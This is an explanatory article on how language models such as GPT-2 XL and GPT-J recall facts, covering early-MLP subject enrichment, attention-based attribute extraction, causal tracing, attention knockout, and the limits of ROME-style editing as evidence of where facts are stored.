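# How language models recall facts: subject enrichment by early MLPs and attribute extraction by attention heads

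## The recall task and the model parts involved

Language models answer many factual questions from memory. Given "Beats Music is owned by", a model with no search engine or reference text will often continue with "Apple". The fact must therefore be stored in some form in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Factual recall is the process that uses those numbers to produce the right next word. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, have spent several years investigating this process. Parts of the network have to connect Beats Music with Apple and select Apple from everything else that the parameters store about Beats Music.

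Much of the early evidence comes from two models. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-J, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2021, has 28 layers and 6 billion. Both are far smaller than the models of 2026 but have the same broad design, the transformer.

### Subject, relation and attribute

Researchers write a fact as a triplet (s, r, a). In the running example, the subject s is "Beats Music", the relation r is "is owned by" and the attribute a is "Apple". *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses o, for "object", in place of a. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), which gives the most influential account of recall, a three-step one, treats everything in the prompt outside the subject as expressing the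 relation.

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The name "Pietro Mennea", for example, splits into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". Because the model predicts one token at a time, the "attribute" in these experiments may be only the first piece of the right answer, such as "Wash" for "Washington".

Two positions in the prompt matter most. The last subject position holds the subject's last token, here "Music". The final position holds the prompt's last token, here "by". The model predicts the next token from the vector at the final position, so whatever it retrieves about Beats Music must reach that position.

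GPT-style models are autoregressive, meaning that each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. In "Beats Music is owned by", the subject comes first, so the vector at "Music" cannot depend on "is owned by". It would be the same if the prompt went on to ask when the service started or who founded it. If the network recalls facts at that position, it must do so before it has processed the question, so it is useful to recall many of them. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes recall at the subject as making information available to later positions where it might be useful. The architecture also allows the network to carry the subject's identity forward and look up the answer at the final position, once the relation is known. Which strategy a given model uses is an empirical question, and most of the disagreement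 about factual recall concerns it.

Some prompts put part of the relation before the subject, as in "The headquarter of WWE is in". The vector at "WWE" can then already contain information about the relation.

### The residual stream

A transformer first converts each token into a vector, its embedding, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. At each position a running vector collects the results. Geva and colleagues write the update as

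$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, and $x_i^{\ell-1}$ is the vector at that position after the previous layer. The layer's attention heads add $a_i^{\ell}$, which can contain information from other positions. Its MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feedforward sublayer) adds $m_i^{\ell}$, which depends only on the vector at position $i$. The formula leaves out layer normalization, a rescaling step that complicates the algebra without changing the overall account much. In GPT-2 the MLP's input includes the attention output of its own layer, while GPT-J runs the two in parallel, so its MLP uses only $x_i^{\ell-1}$.

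In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own. Layers read from it and add to it, and what a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. An attribute that an MLP writes into the stream at "Music" in layer 5 can therefore still be there for an attention head to read in layer 30.

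### Attention heads

Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions, so any contribution that "Beats Music" makes to the prediction at "by" has to pass through them. Leaving out the layer index, a single head writes to position $i$ the sum

$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

The attention scores $A_{ij}$ determine how much the head reads from each position $j$ when it writes to position $i$. The head computes them by comparing the vector at $i$ with the vector at each position up to and including $i$. For each $i$, the scores are positive and add up to one. The head then transforms the vector at each source position with the OV matrix $W_{OV}$, a linear map that is the same for every prompt, and adds the results at $i$, weighted by the scores. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two parts are separable. For example, if a head at "by" gives "Music" a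 score of 0.6, it adds 0.6 times the transformed "Music" vector, plus smaller contributions from other positions.

When the subject comes first, the relation doesn't affect the vector at "Music" or the OV matrix, so it can only affect how strongly each head attends to "Music". A head that attends there writes the same content, in a larger or smaller amount, whether the prompt is about the owner or the founding date. The right attribute must therefore be selected through which heads are active, or by later components.

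Each head also works in a small subspace, often 64 or 128 dimensions of a stream that can have thousands, so it picks up only part of what the source vector contains. Beckmann and Queloz point out that a head reads other positions as they are at its own layer. A head in layer 30 therefore cannot use information that first appears at "Music" in layer 35.

### MLPs as keys and values

An MLP takes the vector at one position, multiplies it by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by another matrix to get back to the original size. With biases left out, the same computation can take the form of a sum:

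$$m = \sum_{u} \sigma(x \cdot k_u)\, v_u$$

Each $k_u$ is a key and each $v_u$ is its value. The product $x \cdot k_u$ measures how well the input matches the key, and the function $\sigma$ suppresses poor matches. The MLP then sums the values, each weighted by $\sigma(x \cdot k_u)$. A layer typically has four times as many key-value pairs as the residual stream has dimensions.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed interpreting MLPs as key-value memories in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. In the 16-layer model they studied, individual keys responded to recognizable patterns in the text, such as passages about television shows, and values in the upper layers tended to favour tokens likely to come next. Later work presents MLPs the same way, including *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024)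 and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

Unlike a dictionary, which returns one entry, an MLP memory returns a blend of every value whose key matches the input, and hundreds of keys may match at once. A fact such as "Beats Music belongs to Apple" need not have an entry of its own. In Meng and colleagues' version of this memory, the key is the whole pattern of activity across the layer, and the entire second matrix acts as the store. Saying that an MLP "stores" a fact therefore does not imply that a single neuron stores it.

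### The vocabulary projection

To check whether a vector inside the network has anything to do with Apple, researchers most often use the vocabulary projection, which reuses the model's own output step. At the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by its output matrix to get a score for each token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2 and GPT-J). The vocabulary projection applies the same matrix to vectors from earlier in the network, or to the output of a single component. A pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, introduced the technique in 2020 as the "logit lens".

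The additive structure of the stream partly justifies the method. Ferrando and colleagues show that the final score for "Apple" is a sum of contributions from each head, each MLP and the original embedding, so it makes sense to ask how much each component adds. Researchers also project parameters. Geva, Bastings and colleagues found an MLP value in layer 20 of GPT-2 that is strongly active at the subject "Beats Music" and whose top tokens include "Technologies", "Apple", "iPod" and "iOS". They picked this example by hand, so it illustrates the method but gives little evidence of how often such values occur.

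The method is weakest in early layers, where the three-step account places its first step. Projection assumes that an intermediate vector already has the format that the output matrix takes as input, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. Geva, Schuster and colleagues called this assumption naive in 2020 and suggested that lower layers may work in a different space. The assumption fails badly for some models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the top token for BLOOM and OPT 125M was often just the input token in more than half of the layers. To address this, the paper introduces the tuned lens, which applies a learned correction for each layer before projecting. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that in early layers the plain projection mostly ranks tokens outside the thousand most common ones at the top. This is probably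 just because most tokens fall in that group, and an uninformative ranking would look much the same.

Beckmann and Queloz, by contrast, see support for a single shared space in the fact that projected predictions usually change gradually from layer to layer. This argument seems fair for the middle and upper layers but weaker for the lowest ones.

Even a clean projection may show information that the model never uses. Conversely, *PatchLens* (2026) warns that information later layers rely on may never appear as a top-ranked token. So if "Apple" is missing from the projection of an early vector at "Music", that is poor evidence that the network has not yet retrieved it. Testing what the model uses requires interventions, which change something inside the network and measure the effect on the answer.

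### The CounterFact prompts

Most of the experiments draw their prompts from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues built to test methods for editing facts inside a model. Each of its 21,919 records contains a prompt, its true answer, a false answer for the editor to insert, paraphrases of the prompt, and prompts about similar subjects. The material comes from ParaRel, an earlier collection of paraphrased fact prompts, and from Wikidata, according to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024). Studies of recall use only the true facts.

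They also discard every prompt that the model gets wrong, since there is no successful recall to trace. This leaves 1,209 prompts for GPT-2 XL and a sample of 1,199 for GPT-J. However, a right answer does not show that the model remembered the fact. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Astrid Lindgren was born in", which a model can complete with "Sweden" either because it has stored the fact or because the name sounds Swedish. CounterFact leaves a lot of room for such shortcuts, as its 20,391 subjects share only 749 different answers.

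Saynova and colleagues searched the 1,209 GPT-2 XL prompts for such cases. They replaced the subject with a neutral word such as "He" or "It" and checked whether the same answer still appeared among the model's top ten predictions. For people, they also asked in which city or country the name is common. These tests flagged 510 prompts. About 478 others passed and concerned subjects with enough Wikipedia traffic that the model had probably memorized the fact. The rest had obscure subjects or no clear classification. A few prompts are defective. Eight contain "not", so the "correct" answer makes the sentence false, and one ends "professionally plays the sport of ice", which reveals the answer, "hockey".

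The count of 510 may include facts the model knew, because an answer in the top ten for "He" shows only that a shortcut was available. Still, an average over all 1,209 prompts probably mixes real recall with educated guessing, which may use different mechanisms.

### The three-step account

Geva, Bastings and colleagues studied these prompts mainly by blocking attention between chosen positions to see which blocks damaged the answer. They proposed that recall happens in three steps. First, early MLPs add many attributes of Beats Music to the vector at "Music", a step called subject enrichment. Second, information about the relation, "is owned by", moves to the final position. Third, attention heads in the upper layers use the information at the final position to extract the requested attribute, "Apple", from the enriched subject vector, a step called attribute extraction. The heads often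 do more than copy, because their own parameters map the subject to the attribute. Meng and colleagues had earlier proposed a similar account, in which MLPs in the middle layers recall the facts and attention at higher layers copies the result to the last token. The newer account gives more weight to the lowest MLPs and to the attention heads.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, propose an alternative mechanism for some relations. In their account, the subject itself appears at the final position, and an MLP there applies the relation by adding a nearly fixed vector that turns Poland into Warsaw and China into Beijing.

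## Tracing information flow with attention knockout and patching

Most of the evidence for the three-step account comes from two kinds of intervention. Activation patching replaces a vector inside the network with one from another run and measures how the answer changes, to find which vectors carry the information needed for the answer. Attention knockout prevents one position from reading another, to find when that information moves.

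### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues used a form of activation patching that they call causal tracing. It compares three runs on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers save every internal vector.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, so that the network loses much of the information about which building the prompt concerns. The noise is large, with three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings.
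3. In the restored run, they start from the same noisy embeddings but overwrite the vector at one position and layer with the saved clean one. Everything after that point runs as usual.

If the probability of "Seattle" recovers in the third run, the restored vector carries information that is enough to bring back some of the answer. The size of the recovery is the indirect effect:

$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(a) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(a)$$

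Meng and colleagues repeated this for every position and layer over 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, with ten noise samples per statement. On average, the noise cut the probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%.

Restoration had strong effects in two places, called the late site and the early site. The late site is the final position in the last layers. An effect there is expected, since restoring the last layer's vector at that position gives back the clean answer exactly. The early site is the last subject position, here the last token of "Needle", in the middle layers. Restoring a single vector there, at layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the drop caused by the noise. The architecture doesn't guarantee an effect at this position.

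The vector at the early site accumulates the outputs of earlier layers, so its effect does not show which components produced it. Meng and colleagues therefore restored MLP and attention outputs separately. Restoring a single output had a negligible effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the last subject position, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs 1.6. At the final position, attention mattered more, and its effect was strongest when the restored layers were centred on layer 32.

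They also ran a test known as severing, in which they restored a clean vector at the last subject position but froze the later MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Clean vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of it. Freezing attention outputs instead made no similar difference. This suggests that a low-layer vector identifies the subject, and that the MLPs above it turn this into something the model can use to answer, finishing by the higher layers. Severing can miss a component's contribution, however. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), Choe, Cho and colleagues found that severing the early attention layers in Qwen models barely changes the result, although other tests show that these layers matter.

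Meng and colleagues also found the early site in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, though attention in the first layers seems to play a larger role in those models than in GPT-2. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) finds the same site, with a weaker peak, in models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right.

This pattern holds on average, but individual facts depart from it. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive vectors are at "Windows", and the last words of the name matter little. For "Mitsubishi Electric", the word "Electric" is not needed to identify the company's Tokyo headquarters. In such cases an earlier word already identifies the answer, so the model does not need the rest of the name.

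### Attention knockout

Restoring a vector at "Needle" shows that the information is present there, but not when the final position reads it or whether it does so directly. Geva and colleagues designed attention knockout to answer those questions.

A head gets its attention scores by passing raw scores through the softmax function, which exponentiates them and divides by their sum. Attention knockout adds minus infinity to the raw score for a chosen pair of positions. If position $r$ is reading and position $c$ is the one it reads from, the intervention sets

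$$M_{rc}^{\ell+1,\,j} = -\infty \quad \text{for every head } j$$

where $M$ is the mask that the model adds to the raw scores at layer $\ell+1$. Since the exponential of minus infinity is zero, position $r$ receives nothing from position $c$ in that layer. This is the same mechanism that prevents GPT-style models from looking ahead at later tokens, so the method only has to add a few entries to an existing mask.

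Suppose a model is processing "Beats Music is owned by", and we block "by" from reading the subject's tokens in some layers. The vectors at "Beats" and "Music" stay the same, and only the final position changes. If the probability of "Apple" falls, it must be because the final position can no longer read the subject directly in those layers. Causal tracing tests where restoring a clean vector repairs a damaged run, whereas knockout damages one connection in an otherwise normal run. Knockout therefore doesn't require choosing how to corrupt a prompt.

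Geva and colleagues ran the experiment on their 1,209 prompts for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J. For each layer, they blocked attention from the final position to a group of positions, across a window of nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. They measured the relative change in the probability of the model's answer, so a 60% drop would take a probability from 0.5 to 0.2.

Blocking the subject's positions in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60%. Blocking the non-subject positions, which represent the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%. The relation's effect peaks in earlier layers than the subject's, so the final position takes in the relation before it reads from the subject. This order is the main reason for describing extraction as a query from the final position to an already enriched subject vector.

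To find which of the subject's tokens matters, a follow-up experiment blocked the final position from attending to all subject positions except one, leaving open the first, the next-to-last or the last in turn. When the last subject position was among the blocked ones, the prediction in GPT-2 XL typically lost 50% to 100% of its probability. When only the last subject position stayed open, the prediction usually remained intact. Causal tracing, a different method, also points to this position. The result makes sense given the architecture, because the last subject position is the only one in the name that can draw on all the others.

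Later studies find a similar flow in other models. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) adapts the method to Mamba models, which pass information between positions without attention. There too, blocking the subject's tokens in the later-middle layers caused a notable drop. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) measured the size of attention's contribution from the subject to the final position in Llama-3-8B. The contribution is large in the middle layers when the model answers correctly. It is just as large for wrong answers that depend on the subject, and smaller for wrong answers that do not. Strong flow from the subject therefore shows that the answer depends on the subject, but not that the model has recalled a true fact.

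*Back to the Question* (2026) applies the same mask to a vision-language task to trace how distracting images cause errors. It also adds bootstrap intervals, which show how much an effect varies when the test items are resampled.

### Leaks, the first token and window size

Geva and colleagues note that information leakage limits the method. Blocking attention from "by" to "Music" in layers 25 to 33 doesn't remove information that "by" already received from "Music" in layer 10. They block a range of layers partly for this reason, but a nine-layer window in a 48-layer model leaves most layers open. Information can also travel indirectly, from "Music" to "owned" and then from "owned" to "by". A small drop in the answer's probability is therefore weak evidence that a position is unimportant.

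Indirect routes also complicate the result of blocking the relation. In a prompt that starts with the subject, the vectors at "is" and "owned" may already contain information about Beats Music, and losing that information could cause some of the 35% to 45% drop. This probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since blocking the relation has its effect in earlier layers than blocking the subject, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of losing subject information from that of losing relation information.

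The first token of the prompt also complicates the results. Geva and colleagues found that blocking attention from the final position to the first usually lowers the probability substantially, whichever token is there, and they attribute this to a positional bias in GPT-like models. Many CounterFact prompts begin with the subject, so part of the subject's apparent importance may come from its position. When they repeated the experiment without ever blocking the first position, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the drop from blocking the non-subject positions, which contain the relation, shrank from about 20% to less than 5%.

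Clear peaks remained for both the subject and the relation, in different layers, so the ordering still holds in this check. The 40% figure seems safer to quote. It could be too low, though, because when the subject opens the prompt, leaving the first position unblocked keeps part of the subject readable, or all of it if the subject is one token.

Geva and colleagues tried windows of 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 layers and found the same two stages, with larger drops for wider windows, so the "up to 60%" figure for GPT-2 XL depends on the window used. The one exception was a one-layer window in GPT-2 XL, where blocking the relation made no noticeable difference. Geva and colleagues suggest that the model processes the relation over several layers and can easily make up for the loss of any one. The method can therefore identify a band of layers for the relation but not a single layer.

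Work on other interventions has identified two further problems. The first is that the softmax still makes the attention weights add up to one after a block, so the head spreads the lost weight over the remaining positions. Suppose a head at "by" gives 0.7 to the subject's tokens, 0.2 to "owned" and 0.1 to "by". After the subject's tokens are blocked, it gives about 0.67 to "owned" and 0.33 to "by". The head loses the subject's information, and it also writes more than three times as much from the other tokens. Some of the measured damage may come from that increase.

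The same redistribution can hide the effect of a knockout. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes cases where two positions hold the same information, so blocking one leaves the head's output unchanged because the attention weight moves to the other. Blocking all the subject's positions together, as in the main experiment, avoids this problem within the subject, but the head may still read copies of the information elsewhere.

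The second problem is that models can compensate when an intervention disables part of the computation. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) found that, for most facts, more than one set of layers can compute the attribute from the subject. It is unclear whether a model uses the extra sets when run without intervention.

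These problems affect the size of a drop more than whether one occurs. If blocking attention in one band of layers causes a large drop, and the same block elsewhere changes little, that is still good evidence that information needed for the answer moves in those layers. The size of the drop is only a rough measure.

### How the corruption shapes a patching result

Causal tracing results also depend on method, including the choice of noise. Meng and colleagues got substantially the same results when they also corrupted the token after the subject, and noise matched to the observed distribution of embeddings produced usable traces too. But noise of one standard deviation instead of three hardly lowered the probability of the correct answer, leaving too small a drop to measure recovery.

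Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding noise to the subject with replacing it with a similar subject of the same length. For example, they replaced "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum", so that the corrupted prompt is an ordinary sentence with its own answer, "Rome". They built 145 such pairs from CounterFact and patched the MLP outputs at the last subject position of GPT-2 XL in five-layer windows. They saw the clear peak around layer 16 that Meng and colleagues had reported when they used noise, but the peak was not salient when they replaced subjects. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

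Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states that don't occur in training. Their evidence comes from a separate task, in which GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. Certain heads normally put 0.58 of their attention on that name. When the researchers swap the names, the heads do the same with the roles reversed. When they add noise, the heads split their attention almost evenly between the names, 0.26 to 0.21, so the noise disturbs the mechanism as well as removing the information. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement wherever possible, but they don't conclude that the results from noise are illusory, and for some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J the replaced prompts gave the sharper peak.

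Other choices of method also make the peak look larger. Meng and colleagues measured recovery by the probability of the right answer. Zhang and Nanda also used the logit difference, which compares the model's raw output scores for the right answer and a wrong one, such as "Paris" and "Rome". With replaced subjects, patching the last subject position had 4.33 times the effect of patching the middle subject positions when they measured probability, but only 1.22 times when they measured the logit difference. Patching three, five or ten MLP layers together also gave a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the effects of patching each layer alone. The peak for single layers was fairly weak.

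Corrupting the input with noise, measuring effects in probability and patching wide windows of layers all make the early site look sharper than the alternatives do, and the original experiment on MLPs used all three. It is reasonable to trust that the MLPs at the last subject position contribute, but to doubt that their contribution is as concentrated as the experiment suggested. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) reports that researchers have not used noise much recently, because whether it works depends heavily on the noise level.

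Causal tracing results also depend on the wording of the prompt. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced three phrasings of the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and the traces pointed to layers 16, 12 and 20. This was an exploratory check with a handful of facts, but it suggests that a trace locates a region of the network rather than a single layer.

### Does tracing show where to edit?

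Meng and colleagues also tested their account by changing the model. Their editor, ROME, modifies the second matrix of one MLP so that the subject's vector produces an output that leads to a new answer. The modification is rank-one (the product of one column vector and one row vector), and it acts only to the extent that the input matches a single direction. They chose the layer from the average causal traces, and the edits worked well, but this does not necessarily mean that the facts were stored there.

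Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits work best at the layers where causal tracing shows the strongest effect, as they should if tracing finds where a fact is stored. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and used ROME to insert a false answer for each at nine layers. They then compared the success of each edit with the tracing effect for that fact and layer.

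Causal tracing effects barely predict how well ROME edits a fact in GPT-J. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, while the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Using both explained 94.8%. Many facts had their strongest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9, where the editors operate, but ROME could still change them.

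ROME's success varied little between layers, so almost any predictor would struggle to explain the variation. It achieved 99% of the possible improvement at layer 6 and more than 96% at every tested layer except the last. Hase and colleagues also repeated the analysis with other measures of success, other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Averaged over these editing experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance. Much of the variance was therefore left for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. That largest gain came from an artificial task in which the edit had to produce the right answer from a noisy subject, the same input that causal tracing uses.

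This result undermines two inferences that Meng and colleagues relied on. They took a strong causal trace at a layer as a reason to edit there, and a successful edit as evidence that the layer stored the fact. But edits succeed almost everywhere, so a successful edit can't show where a fact is stored. The finding does fit Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well.

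Hase and colleagues say that causal tracing and editing answer different questions: where the vectors carry information about a fact, and where an intervention would best change it. Their result therefore does not show that the traces are wrong. They still credit tracing with revealing the role of MLP outputs at the last subject position, and note that ROME works better on average there than at other tokens. The knockout results do not depend on editing, and Geva and colleagues cite the mismatch as one reason to study how models retrieve facts, and not just where they store them. Hase and colleagues tested only short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

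Hase and colleagues propose that an edit can work in a layer that doesn't hold the fact if it is strong enough to override what other layers add to the residual stream. An example from Benz and colleagues fits this explanation. GPT-2 XL completes "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa", and under the vocabulary projection a token related to that answer first reaches the top ten at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changes the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" is already the top token at layer 24.

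Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give a more exact mechanism. Consider two directions in the space of an MLP's internal activations. The first, $v_1$, differs between subjects, but the MLP's second matrix maps it to zero, so it has no effect on the output. The second, $v_2$, would change the answer if it moved, but it normally stays the same from prompt to prompt. Now patch from prompt A into prompt B along the combined direction $(v_1 + v_2)/\sqrt{2}$. The size of the change comes entirely from $v_1$, but the patch moves the activation along both, so $v_2$ shifts by

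$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, v_1 \cdot (\text{act}_A - \text{act}_B)$$

and the answer changes. The intervention has switched on a pathway that the model was not using. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction in this way is approximately equivalent to a rank-one edit. ROME can therefore succeed in an MLP that plays no part in recalling the fact.

Better localization may still help editing. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mechanistic Unlearning* on three larger models, Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. Training only the components that causal tracing or similar methods selected was often no better than training the whole model. They then looked for MLPs by their role in recall. For CounterFact, they identified the components that write the answer directly to the output, then the MLPs that contribute most through those components. Edits confined to these MLPs held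 up better when the researchers rephrased the question as multiple choice, and when they retrained the model on half of the edited facts to see whether the other half came back.

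## How early MLPs add attributes to the subject token

The patching and knockout experiments show that the model needs the vector at "Music", but they don't show what that vector contains. Geva and colleagues used the vocabulary projection to examine the contents of such vectors. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the vector at the last token of "Iron Man" projects to tokens such as "Marvel", "Ultron", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". At layer 22 of GPT-J, the vector for "Joe Montana" projects to "NFL", "quarterback", "football" and "retired". These lists look like general associations with the subject, as one would expect if the model retrieves facts before reaching the part of the prompt that specifies which one is needed.

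### The attributes rate

To measure this over many subjects, Geva and colleagues defined the attributes rate, the share of the projection's 50 top tokens that also occur in a set of candidate attributes for the subject:

$$\text{attributes rate} = \frac{|T_{50} \cap A_s|}{50}$$

Here $T_{50}$ is the set of top tokens and $A_s$ is the candidate set for subject $s$. To build $A_s$, they used BM25, a standard search algorithm based on shared words, to retrieve 100 Wikipedia paragraphs for each subject. They kept only paragraphs with the subject's exact name in the text or title, which left an average of 50 to 60 per subject. They split these into tokens and removed duplicates, common words such as "the", and tokens of fewer than three characters. The sets average 1,154 tokens for GPT-2 XL and 1,073 for GPT-J.

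That is about 2% of the vocabulary, so 50 random tokens would score about 2%. The realistic baseline is probably higher, because words like "National" and "career" appear in paragraphs about many subjects.

The rate at the last subject position rises through the layers to almost 50%. In the middle and upper layers, it is far higher than at the first subject token, the token after the subject or the final position. Blocking attention from the final position to the subject also hurts the prediction most in these layers.

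The rate can miss real attributes because a token counts only if it matches a candidate exactly. Choe and colleagues therefore count a token if a separate language model judges it similar enough in meaning to some candidate. This catches synonyms but also makes loosely related words more likely to count.

Overcounting seems the more serious problem. A token counts if it appears in a paragraph that mentions the subject, whether or not it describes the subject. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, GPT-2 XL's top tokens include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The last two would raise the rate if they appeared in any retrieved paragraph.

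### Removing MLP and attention updates

The attributes could come from the embeddings of the subject's tokens, from attention or from the MLPs. Geva and colleagues first projected the embeddings. The highest-scoring token in each subject's name had an average attributes rate of 19.3% in GPT-2 XL and 28.6% in GPT-J. This is a generous baseline because the token is chosen separately for each subject. The mean of the name's embeddings scored only 4.1% and 11.5%. The words in a name therefore carry some associations, as "Music" does in "Beats Music", but not enough to explain the rate in the upper layers.

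Sublayer knockout compares attention with the MLPs by setting one type of update to zero at the last subject position for ten consecutive layers. The rest of the model runs as usual, and the effect is measured by the attributes rate in a higher layer, such as layer 40 of GPT-2 XL. Unlike attention knockout, this removes everything the chosen sublayers write at the last subject position.

Zeroing the early MLP updates in GPT-2 XL cut the attributes rate by an average of about 88% relative to its original value. Zeroing attention updates cut it by less than 30%. GPT-J showed similar trends. Choe and colleagues ran a version of this experiment with five-layer windows on more models, and early MLPs again mattered most in the GPT family, but not in Qwen models.

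This is good evidence that the early MLPs are necessary for the later attribute-rich vector, but weaker evidence that they write the attributes themselves. Zeroing ten layers changes the input to every later layer at that position, which may stop a later MLP from writing "Apple" as it normally would. A vector missing ten updates is also unlike any the model processed in training.

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) address part of this worry in *The Intrusion Pathway*. When they cancelled the early MLP updates at the subject in five models, including Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-2 XL, the raw output score for the right answer fell by 3.10 to 5.46. The score also fell when they replaced the updates with others, so the drop does not depend on zeroing. But they caution that these interventions remove whole MLP updates, including content unrelated to the attributes they measured.

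### What individual MLP units write

MLP updates are easier to inspect than most parts of the network because each is a weighted sum of fixed value vectors, one per unit, and only the weights change between subjects. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) describes this as retrieval, in which the input triggers stored vectors that already hold the content. "Retrieval" is partly an interpretation, because the same arithmetic can also be read as the matrix combining many inputs to detect a pattern.

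Geva and colleagues took the 100 value vectors that contributed most to the update in each of GPT-2 XL's layers 1 to 20. They projected these to the vocabulary and looked for ones related to the subject. Some of their examples are:

| Subject | Layer, unit | Some of the top tokens |
|---|---|---|
| United Launch Alliance (rocket launches) | 1, 5394 | aircraft, rockets, airspace, aerospace |
| Leonard Bernstein (composer) | 4, 248 | violin, opera, composer, Orchestra |
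| Brett Hull (ice hockey player) | 4, 5536 | League, Hockey, ESPN, NHL |
| Mark Walters (English footballer) | 10, 1078 | midfielder, striker, rebounds, touchdowns |
| Beats Music | 20, 5488 | Technologies, Apple, iPod, iOS |

Most of these units add a topic rather than a fact about the specific subject. "NHL" applies to any professional hockey player in North America. The unit for Mark Walters also promotes "touchdowns" and "rebounds", which are terms from American football and basketball. The unit for Beats Music could be responding to consumer technology companies in general, for which "Apple" is a likely word. If so, the model would have to combine many such units, or use some other part of the network, to identify Apple as the owner.

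Geva and colleagues left counting such units to later work, so the table does not show what share of the MLP update these units make up.

### Whether the projection shows "many attributes"

The projection of the whole vector changes more slowly than one might expect from these early units. For Mark Messier, a Canadian ice hockey player, GPT-2 XL's top tokens at layer 25 include "Jr", "Sr", "era" and "stars", but none are about hockey. By layer 35 they include "Hockey", "NHL", "Rangers" and "Canucks", and by layer 40 "retired", "jersey" and "Oilers". In GPT-J, "ice" and "ring" appear at layer 13, and "hockey", "NHL" and "Canadian" at layer 17.

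If the early MLPs add the attributes, it is odd that hockey is missing from the list halfway through GPT-2 XL. Perhaps the vector already contains the information in a form that the output matrix does not decode well. Or perhaps the early MLPs only prepare the vector, and later layers add the attributes. We can't tell which explanation is right from the attributes rate, because it may rise either when attributes are added or when the projection starts to decode attributes that were already there.

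Geva and colleagues acknowledge that the rate could be rising because the projection is less accurate in early layers. They consider this unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the rate is low at the embeddings and keeps rising in the last few layers, where the projection is more accurate.

The first part of this reply seems fair for GPT-2 XL. The model uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score outputs, so the projection should also work at the bottom of the network. The second part supports real enrichment in the upper layers. Neither part shows how much of the increase in the layers between happens at the layer where the projection first detects it.

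A vector can also produce many related tokens without encoding many attributes. If it encoded little more than "ice hockey", it could still put "NHL", "Hockey", "Leafs" and "Islanders" near the top and have a high rate from that one attribute. GPT-2 XL's lists include the Rangers, Canucks and Oilers, which Messier played for, but also the Leafs and Islanders, which he never played for. The vector at "Messier" is also used to predict the token after the name, which probably explains "Jr".

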